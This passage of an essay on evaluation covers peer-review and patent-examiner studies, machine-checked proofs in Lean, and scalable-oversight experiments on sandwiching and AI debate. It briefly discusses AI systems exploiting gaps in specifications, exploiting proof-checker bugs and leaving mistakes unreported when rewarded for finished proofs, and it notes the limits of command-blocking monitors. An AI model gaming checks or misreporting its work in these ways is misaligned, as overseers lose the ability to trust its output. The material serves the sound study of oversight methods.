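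They then followed the funded projects until the end of 2023. Overall, reviewers' scores predicted the results weakly or not at all, but experts' scores predicted them well. When an expert scored a proposal one step lower on a five-step scale, the project produced 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations on average. Non-experts' scores had no significant relation to results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* seemed to have more influence over funding decisions, but their scores predicted results no better.

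However, experts were too enthusiastic about some proposals in their own field. Franzoni and colleagues divided the ranking into fifths and compared where a reviewer had placed each project with where it ended up. Experts' poor scores were more accurate than those of non-experts, but their top scores were less accurate, and their average error was larger. This is compatible with better prediction, because scores that are too high for some projects can still separate stronger projects from weaker ones.

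If this is right, funders should give an expert's objection more weight than an expert's praise. Adding more experts may not help, because averaging their scores won't remove an enthusiasm they share. But only funded projects had results to compare, so the evidence about poor scores comes from proposals that the foundation supported despite an expert's doubts, presumably because other reviewers saw merit in them. Franzoni and colleagues used a statistical correction for this that assumes a reviewer's workload affects funding but is unrelated to a proposal's quality.

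The foundation also assigned proposals to reviewers partly by expertise, so experts may have received more proposals on mainstream topics, where results are easier to predict. Franzoni and colleagues compared scores given by the same reviewer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Specialised patent examiners

Specialists are stricter among patent examiners too. In *Patent Examiner Specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2018) studied 2.7 million US applications filed between late 2000 and the end of 2012. They measured how many of an examiner's other applications that year belonged to the same narrow class of technology. An examiner's grant rate was 3 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of extra specialisation. Specialists also made applicants add slightly more words to their first claim, which usually narrows it.

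Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists reject more applications because they find relevant prior art more easily. But the same examiner was no stricter with applications in their usual subject than with others. This counts against the explanation, since examiners should also search better in the subjects they see most. Perhaps specialists are stricter people, or work in subjects where more applications deserve rejection. Righi and Simcoe leave open whether the extra rejections were correct, and suggest comparing how often patents from more and less specialised examiners are later invalidated.

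Their main finding also weakens some of the earlier evidence about examiners' errors. Supervisors do not assign applications entirely at random, even within a small group, so strict and lenient examiners may differ partly because they see different inventions. This is less of a problem for the research on promotions because it follows the same examiners over time.

A patent office can also use specialists' knowledge without letting them decide whether to grant the patent. In the Peer-to-Patent trial, which the USPTO ran with New York Law School, outsiders suggested prior art and the examiner made the decision. The trial covered 520 applications. Australia and Japan tried similar schemes.

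This arrangement avoids some favouritism. Li told the American Economic Association that it is hard to get reviewers' information without their conflicts of interest, but an examiner can compare an old document with a claim even if a hostile competitor supplied it. The same approach would help less with a grant proposal, where a specialist often contributes a judgement that a non-specialist can't check. Researchers have done little to establish whether the volunteers improved examiners' decisions. A patent office could find out by opening a random half of eligible applications to volunteers and comparing the decisions with those on the other half.

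### Whether evaluators penalise novelty

Studies of published papers offer some support for a novelty penalty. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) looked for papers whose reference lists combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. These papers took longer to gain recognition, and their citation counts varied more. Researchers in other fields cited them more than usual, but researchers in their own field did not. The novel papers also tended to appear in less-cited journals than expected.

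This last result is consistent with referees at leading journals being cautious, but Wang and colleagues saw only where papers were published. Researchers with unusual papers may not have submitted them to the leading journals. Information Matters' *higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study of about 700,000 publications in which journals took longer to handle papers that were more novel. The delay could mean that referees resisted these papers, or just that they needed more time to understand them.

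Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues had better data for this question because they could see rejected manuscripts as well as published ones. In their 2022 study of submissions to 49 journals in biology and physics, the most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. A working paper from the project, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2021), reports that referees at the top journal neither favoured nor penalised novelty, while editors strongly favoured it. Referees disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). Favouring manuscripts that referees agreed on would therefore not have put novel work at a disadvantage.

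These results may be compatible, because a grant proposal describes work not yet done, while a manuscript describes finished work. Suppose 80 of 100 conventional projects succeed, but only 30 of 100 novel ones. A grant panel would be right to score the novel proposals lower on average. A journal would mostly receive papers from the projects that succeeded, and could also be right to prefer the novel ones.

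The studies also measured novelty differently. Teplitskiy and colleagues gave each manuscript two scores, one for how unusual its more surprising combinations of cited journals were and one for how conventional its typical combination was. A manuscript could score highly on both if it added a few surprising connections to familiar material. Conventional manuscripts did better too, by an even wider margin of 16 percentage points between the top and bottom fifths. In the medical competition, a proposal counted as highly novel only if a large share of its keyword pairs were new, and evaluators preferred some novelty to none. Both studies are therefore consistent with evaluators who like a new idea in a familiar setting but distrust a proposal that is unfamiliar throughout.

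Evaluators' own impressions of novelty are different again, because evaluators may not recognise an old method under new names, as happened with one of the Stanford group's AI proposals. A librarian using standard keywords would be less likely to make this mistake, because renaming a method doesn't change the keywords that describe it.

Discussion among evaluators may add to any penalty for novelty. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes field experiments in which 369 evaluators scored novel projects, saw scores attributed to other evaluators and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. If closer evaluators notice more flaws, one of them could pull down a whole panel's scores, whether or not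 those flaws matter.

### Whether a penalty would be a mistake

Even a genuine novelty penalty might be justified if novel projects fail more often. Suppose a conventional project is certain to produce 5 units of value, while a novel one has a 10% chance of producing 40 and otherwise produces nothing. The novel project is worth only 4 units on average, so an evaluator would be right to score it lower. But a funder that can support 100 projects and wants a few major discoveries might still prefer novel ones. The evaluator would have judged the project's average value accurately, but the funder cares more about the chance of a major discovery.

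Late recognition makes such judgements difficult to check. Franzoni and colleagues followed projects for at least five years, and Li used papers published soon after each decision. A reviewer who backed an unusual project might look wrong on either measure but be proved right a decade later. Experts' excessive enthusiasm doesn't seem to come from a taste for novelty. When Franzoni and colleagues checked a subset of proposals, experts did not generally favour the novel ones.

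Christoph Riedl, a researcher on the medical experiment, suggested to Times Higher Education that funders could measure a proposal's novelty with keywords and take that into account. This might work until applicants learned about it. They could then add an unrelated technique to an ordinary proposal to create new keyword pairs. Any automated novelty score would encourage similar tricks.

### Judging the author instead of the work

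When evaluators can't judge the content, they can turn to a proxy such as the author's reputation. Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested the effect of reputation in 2022 with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and others no name.

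| Name shown to reviewers | Share recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua, the research associate | 65% |

The paper was the same in every case, so differences in quality can't explain the results. More people agreed to review it when they saw Smith's name, so the groups may have differed a little, but probably not enough to explain a 42-point gap. The study used only one paper in one field, so the usual size of the effect could be quite different.

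An earlier test, reported by Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci in 1982, had no such comparison. They resubmitted 12 published psychology papers, with invented authors and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Three journals noticed, and the rest rejected eight of the other nine papers. This doesn't prove bias towards prestigious institutions, though readers often think it does, because review is inconsistent even when nobody changes the names. In both NeurIPS experiments, a second committee rejected about half the papers that the first accepted, so the psychology journals would probably have rejected several of the nine papers under the original authors' names too.

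A reviewer who can't follow an argument may reasonably trust someone who has often been right, and Goldman counts a good track record as evidence. But an editor usually wants a referee to supply new evidence about the paper. If the referee relies on Smith's reputation and the editor then gives the paper more weight for the same reason, they count that reputation twice. Reputation is least informative when authors move into a new field, since their record there is short.

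Someone who can judge a paper's content should need the author's name less, but Huber and colleagues did not test whether the name had less effect on closer experts. Overseers of AI who know which model produced a piece of work could also be tempted to judge it by the model's reputation. A model's good record on routine programming is weak evidence that its new safety argument is sound. Developers could run a similar test by giving reviewers the same output under different models' names.

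### Choosing overseers for AI systems

None of these researchers studied the oversight of AI, but a developer choosing people to check an AI system's research has to decide how much to pay for specialists. The value of closer experts depends on whether they are stricter, better informed or both.

The evaluator in the earlier example approves 90% of good work and 40% of bad work. This evaluator could become stricter without learning anything by approving only work that makes a stronger impression. If impressions of good and bad work follow two bell curves of equal width, an evaluator strict enough to approve only 70% of the good work will approve about 16% of the bad. A better-informed expert might approve the same 16% of bad work but still approve 90% of the good. The table shows how the stricter evaluator and the better-informed expert would each handle 300 good submissions and 700 bad ones.

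| Evaluator | Good work approved | Bad work approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 270 | 280 | 51% |
| Same knowledge, but stricter | 210 | 109 | 34% |
| Better informed | 270 | 109 | 29% |

The stricter evaluator's approvals are much more reliable than the original's and nearly as reliable as the expert's. It differs from the expert in the 60 good submissions it turned away. A developer who looked only at the errors that got through might miss this and conclude that strictness was nearly as good as expertise. If an AI system can easily produce more ideas, as Leike hopes, losing those submissions may not matter much, and the developer could ask cheaper reviewers to raise their standards, but the expert is worth paying for if good ideas are rare.

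To tell reviewers' strictness from their knowledge, a developer needs to assign work to close and distant reviewers at random and know which work was good. Few studies have had both. Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals at random but had no measure of how the research turned out, while Franzoni and colleagues had results but no random assignment. Li came closest, using citations to measure quality and the structure of NIH committees as a substitute for random assignment.

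AI developers could run this test more easily than funders. They could randomly assign programs, some with planted faults and some without, to reviewers with different backgrounds. They would need to record how often each group rejected sound work as well as how often it approved faulty work. The test would be harder to run on fuzzy tasks, where the developer may have no established answers to score the reviewers against.

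The medical experiment also covered a fairly narrow range of distances between the evaluators' expertise and the proposals. The evaluators were all accomplished researchers at one medical school, averaging 101 publications each, so even the most distant knew how medical research works. A reviewer from outside science might miss a proposal's promise as well as its flaws, in which case greater distance might no longer raise scores. If an AI system produces work in a field that no person has mastered, there may be no close expert to evaluate it.

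## Whether a machine check can replace understanding

When no referee can fully understand a result, people can try to break it into steps small enough for a computer to check. Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest, partly because ordinary review failed to settle whether two famous proofs were correct.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The mathematician Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it, and an editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. The journal still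 published the proof in 2005.

Hales had by then started a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form a computer could check. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The team finished in 2014. Along the way it published a list of errors in the original proof, none of them fatal.

The other proof concerns the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually much larger than c, but it can be smaller. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture is that if we raise the product to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases.

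Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof in 2012, in four papers of more than 500 pages that relied on a theory few others could understand. In 2018 the mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto and concluded that one crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists outside his circle have not accepted the proof. In June 2026 a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, listed Mochizuki's theory among the work under way and labelled three other projects "completed".

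Hales's referees could follow the steps but had too many to check, and a computer can take over that checking. In Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, the experts disagree about whether a step is valid. A formal proof would settle this, but someone would first have to state the step precisely. If Mochizuki's critics tried to do that and failed, he could again say that they had misunderstood him.

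### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant needs a formal statement of the theorem and a formal proof. Suppose the theorem is that the square of any odd number is odd. In Lean, "n is odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The user has to supply a whole number m and prove that n² = 2m + 1. The right choice is m = 2k² + 2k, because (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1. If the user supplies 2k² + k instead, the equation is false for most values of k, and Lean rejects the step.

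Authors rarely write out every step of a proof. They use programs that fill in routine algebra, or ask an AI system to write the whole proof. These programs can be unreliable without doing harm, because a small component called the kernel has to accept the finished proof. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, explains in *Riemann con leche* that people need to trust only the kernel. In Carlsmith's terms, the kernel judges the output alone, so the author's reputation and how convincing the proof sounds make no difference.

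Authors can also use earlier results. Hales reports that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors.

People can check a proof by machine without understanding it. Scholze was unsure about one of his complicated proofs and asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, whether it could be checked in the software Lean, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections. The team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using the software as a guide, according to the Lean project.

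That project relied on people to translate the argument into Lean. AI systems now do most of this translation, which mathematicians call autoformalisation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the Kepler proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

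On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude. The release contained 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 20 pages a day would need about 34 years to finish one. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. Alpöge repeatedly guided the model over months of work to produce it.

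Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post listed four questions to ask about any such release, and volunteers answered all four within a day of Alpöge's announcement.

**Is the statement right?** Buzzard gives an example of a bad statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

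Alpöge did not have to write a new statement, because Mathlib already contained one. It states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, while Lean's version has to return something for every input. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition.

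**Does the code compile?** Compiling means getting Lean to process every file without an error, which can be hard when there are millions of lines. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors on the day of its release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the time and result of each check. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got an identical proof file, so the evidence does not come only from Sutherland's checks, which he ran with Claude Code, another Anthropic product.

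**Does it prove that statement?** The code might use the name "RiemannHypothesis" for something easier, change a definition that the statement depends on, or add an assumption that makes the result trivial. To rule these out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the one Alpöge's code proved. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

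**Is the proof valid?** A bug in Lean's kernel could let it accept a false proof. The concern was reasonable, because in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that a malicious program could use to get a false statement accepted, according to Lean's release notes (2026). *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (2026) objected that the theory behind Lean also had gaps, since nobody had proved one of its central properties.

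Volunteers therefore ran several checkers by different authors. The table shows Sutherland's results by the evening of 20 November.

| Checker | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 files, one at a time | Accepted |
| nanoda | The complete exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The complete exported proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 files, one at a time | Accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a time limit |
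| Lean's own kernel | The complete exported proof | Still running |

According to the next day's announcement, Lean's kernel had accepted the exported proof too. Older versions of two checkers could not process it because they didn't support one of its constructions, but no checker found a mistake.

Con-leche matters most here because it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. This addresses much of the worry about Lean's logic as well as about bugs. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, began work on the problem in July, after AI systems became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. He had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked. Someone still has to check the proof about con-leche, but a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would now have to get past several very different programs.

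Only the first question depended on human judgement of the mathematics. Software largely answered the other three, though people still had to choose the tools and interpret the results. The first was also unusually easy to answer, because the statement takes one line and many people had examined the definitions behind it long before anyone offered a proof.

Other statements are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI system wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is some evidence, since a random mistake would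 often make a theorem false and so impossible to prove. But other mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, and rewarding a system for finished proofs does not encourage it to report them.

### A written proof and its Lean version

The Riemann proof had no paper to compare with the code. OpenAI released both a paper and code when it solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time under a suitable force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company's model took a further 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version of the proof.

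Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof doesn't confirm the written one. In their opening example, someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked a chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, and it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the original argument.

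Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches between the Navier-Stokes paper and its code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the code needs five, which makes it weaker. The paper and the code also prove different bounds on an effect of pressure, by different methods. The researchers used a chatbot to help find these differences and compared the two proofs themselves, a comparison they call delicate and very time-consuming.

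They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true, and they don't say that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Their point matters most to people who want to reuse part of the argument. A mathematician who cites the four-derivative lemma can't rely on the Lean check for it and needs a referee to read that part of the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect translator for all mathematical text, but it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) made similar comparisons for Anthropic's proof. Several intermediate results differed from the published ones, but none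 of the differences exposed a mistake in either version.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. They covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the company had tried, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

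OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had repaired another 14 by 10 October, which they call normal for research at the frontier. They also report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

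Buzzard's post a month later shows why that confirmation matters. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered each paper's main result, but readers could easily assume it did because OpenAI had released the code alongside the papers.

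None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. About 55% of the papers had no code, so even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a 17% chance (0.55³) that all three withdrawn papers lacked it. The chance is higher if the papers shared one mistake, and Buzzard attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that anyone can check them against Buzzard's four questions. By 12 November nobody had done this systematically for many of the papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

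Readers can therefore come to treat attached Lean code as a proxy for correctness, like a famous author's name. An overseer who rewards an AI system for attaching formal proofs, without checking what they prove, could end up with many valid proofs of minor results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a hasty one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

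### Proof as a social process

The best-known objection to machine-checked proof long predates these cases. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and mistakes tend to surface along the way. In their view, a formal verification would be too long and dull for anyone to do this with, so it wouldn't deserve the same confidence. The three were writing about proofs that computer programs are correct, and added that the specification of a real program can be as complicated as the program.

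The social process is less reliable than this suggests. Checking the Kepler proof exhausted its referees, and mathematicians have disputed the abc proof for over a decade. Hochster spent 100 hours on a proof about the Jacobian conjecture and approved a flawed argument.

The best reply comes from the computer scientist Robert Pollack, who separated two questions in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998). The first is whether the formal proof follows the rules, which anyone can settle with a simple checker of their own. The second is whether the formal statement means what people think it means, which they can settle only by reading it. On this view people still need a social process, but they can apply it to the statement and the checkers instead of the proof. This is roughly what happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody read the 17 million lines, but many people had examined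 the definition, and dozens of them ran the code.

Pollack's reply deals with whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true. According to Torres, Terence Tao compared the Riemann proof with two other AI-assisted results announced the same day. He placed them on a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean, with the Riemann proof at the Lean-only end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result that mathematicians already accepted.

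Some mathematicians fear that companies will stop looking for explanations. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written it up so that others can follow it.

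But a readable proof can be hard to verify. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same result, written without AI. A specialist had already been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. A reader can learn from such a draft even if the proof fails, but can't yet rely on its conclusion. The Riemann code gives readers a conclusion they can rely on, but they can't learn from the code itself.

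None of these authors was writing about how to oversee AI, but the same distinction applies there. A developer with a checked theorem about a training method can rely on the theorem exactly as stated without knowing why it is true. If the developer later changes the method, the theorem may no longer apply, and someone who understands the proof could tell far more easily whether a similar proof would still work.

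### What people can check outside mathematics

Computer programs are the closest match, since a proof assistant can check that a program meets a formal specification. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) gives examples such as verifying that an organisation's security policies are consistent and work as intended under stated assumptions, or that an automated contract never exposes the organisation to more than a certain loss.

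There is good evidence that machine checking works. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that most of it preserves the meaning of the code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. After six years of processor time, they had found no bugs that made the verified part of CompCert produce wrong code, though they found some bugs in the unverified parts.

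The specification remains the weak point. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but a specification for a hospital's records system might run to thousands of lines, and DeMillo and colleagues' warning applies fully to it. If developers train an AI system to satisfy a specification, optimisation pressure will push the system to exploit whatever the specification left out.

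A laboratory test can serve a similar purpose for physical designs, as it did for Newman's energy machine. A materials scientist, for example, can test whether a new alloy survives a given temperature without following the reasoning that led an AI system to propose it. For such inventions, a patent office could in principle use measurements in place of some of an examiner's judgement about whether they work.

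Tests prove less than a formal proof because they cover only the cases someone tried. A part that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). A month-long furnace test can't show directly how an alloy will behave after 20 years. But a proof that a sorting program is correct covers every possible list, as long as the computer and the compiler work properly.

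Other parts of an evaluator's job have no specification to check against. A proof assistant can't be used to determine whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, which a patent examiner must decide, or whether a result matters, which a journal editor must decide. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting, and that a journal needs to judge both correctness and interest.

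The same limit applies to the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Lean could confirm that a program calculates the score on an honesty test correctly, but not that a model with a good score will stay honest in situations the test didn't cover. It could also confirm that a monitor blocks every command on a list, but not that the list includes every dangerous command.

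## Whether AI assistance makes non-experts reliable judges

Much of what evaluators judge has no specification that a machine could check it against. An overseer who doesn't understand a piece of work could still ask an AI system to explain it, look for mistakes in it or argue against it. Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on such help. But the AI system may also be wrong, and the overseer may not be able to tell.

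Researchers test such methods with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task without help from experts, who score the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. The expert scores give researchers a ground truth that patent offices and journals usually lack, and the non-experts don't see it while they judge.

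*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple version of this experiment, run at Anthropic with published answers in place of experts. In one task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions in specialised subjects. In the other, they had five minutes to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words, too little time to read it all. Participants could talk to a language model in any way they liked.

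| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who used the model did better than either they or the model did alone, but they were overconfident. Their combined vote was right on 81% of the exam questions where it showed the greatest possible confidence.

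The experiment had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each group, who had scored 84% or 89% without help and so didn't count as a non-expert. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do for an overseer of new research.

### Knowledge that the model lacked

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined these data to see how people had used the model. On the exam questions, participants sent it an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, we might expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the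 rest.

A person can score well without any skill at evaluating the model by answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest. Suppose they know the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guess the others. They will score 40% + (60% × 25%) = 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, copying it instead of guessing will raise their score to 40% + (60% × 60%) = 76%. These figures are close to the real ones for the exam questions.

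Now suppose a better model is right 90% of the time and knows everything the person knows. The same strategy scores 90%, as the model does alone, so the person adds nothing. In an experiment with the weaker model, human oversight would have appeared to add 16 percentage points, but this advantage disappears as models improve, which is when people most need a method that works.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, because people may also have longer conversations about harder questions. On the reading task, conversation length made no difference. Participants there often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, a check that a non-expert could do in seconds.

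### Debate between two AI systems

Christiano expected that once informed critics point out flaws, doing good work would become the easier way to pass an evaluation. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, which supplies such a critic. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The method should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

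Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested whether debate helps people judge answers to questions about a story they haven't read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story. In each debate, one defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations from the story. Other judges instead questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two methods.

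A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. The researchers also varied how persuasive the AI systems were by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. An opponent therefore seems to offset some of the danger of selecting AI outputs because judges approve of them, at least when the opponent can quote evidence.

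Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all of them. Compared with a judge working alone, debate clearly helped on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but helped little or not at all on the others. The early successes therefore depended partly on quotations that software had confirmed to be real. An overseer reading a new argument that an AI system is safe has no such text to check quotations against.

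More recent experiments have used real-world questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser.

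| Experiment | Judges | Without debate | With debate | Without adviser | With one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 76% | 48% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

Debate helped people in every case, while a single adviser helped only in the experiments with a hidden story. But in the newest experiment, people still got 42% of two-choice questions wrong after reading a debate. Some groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, improving from 46% to 65% correct. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 51% to 58%, was not statistically significant.

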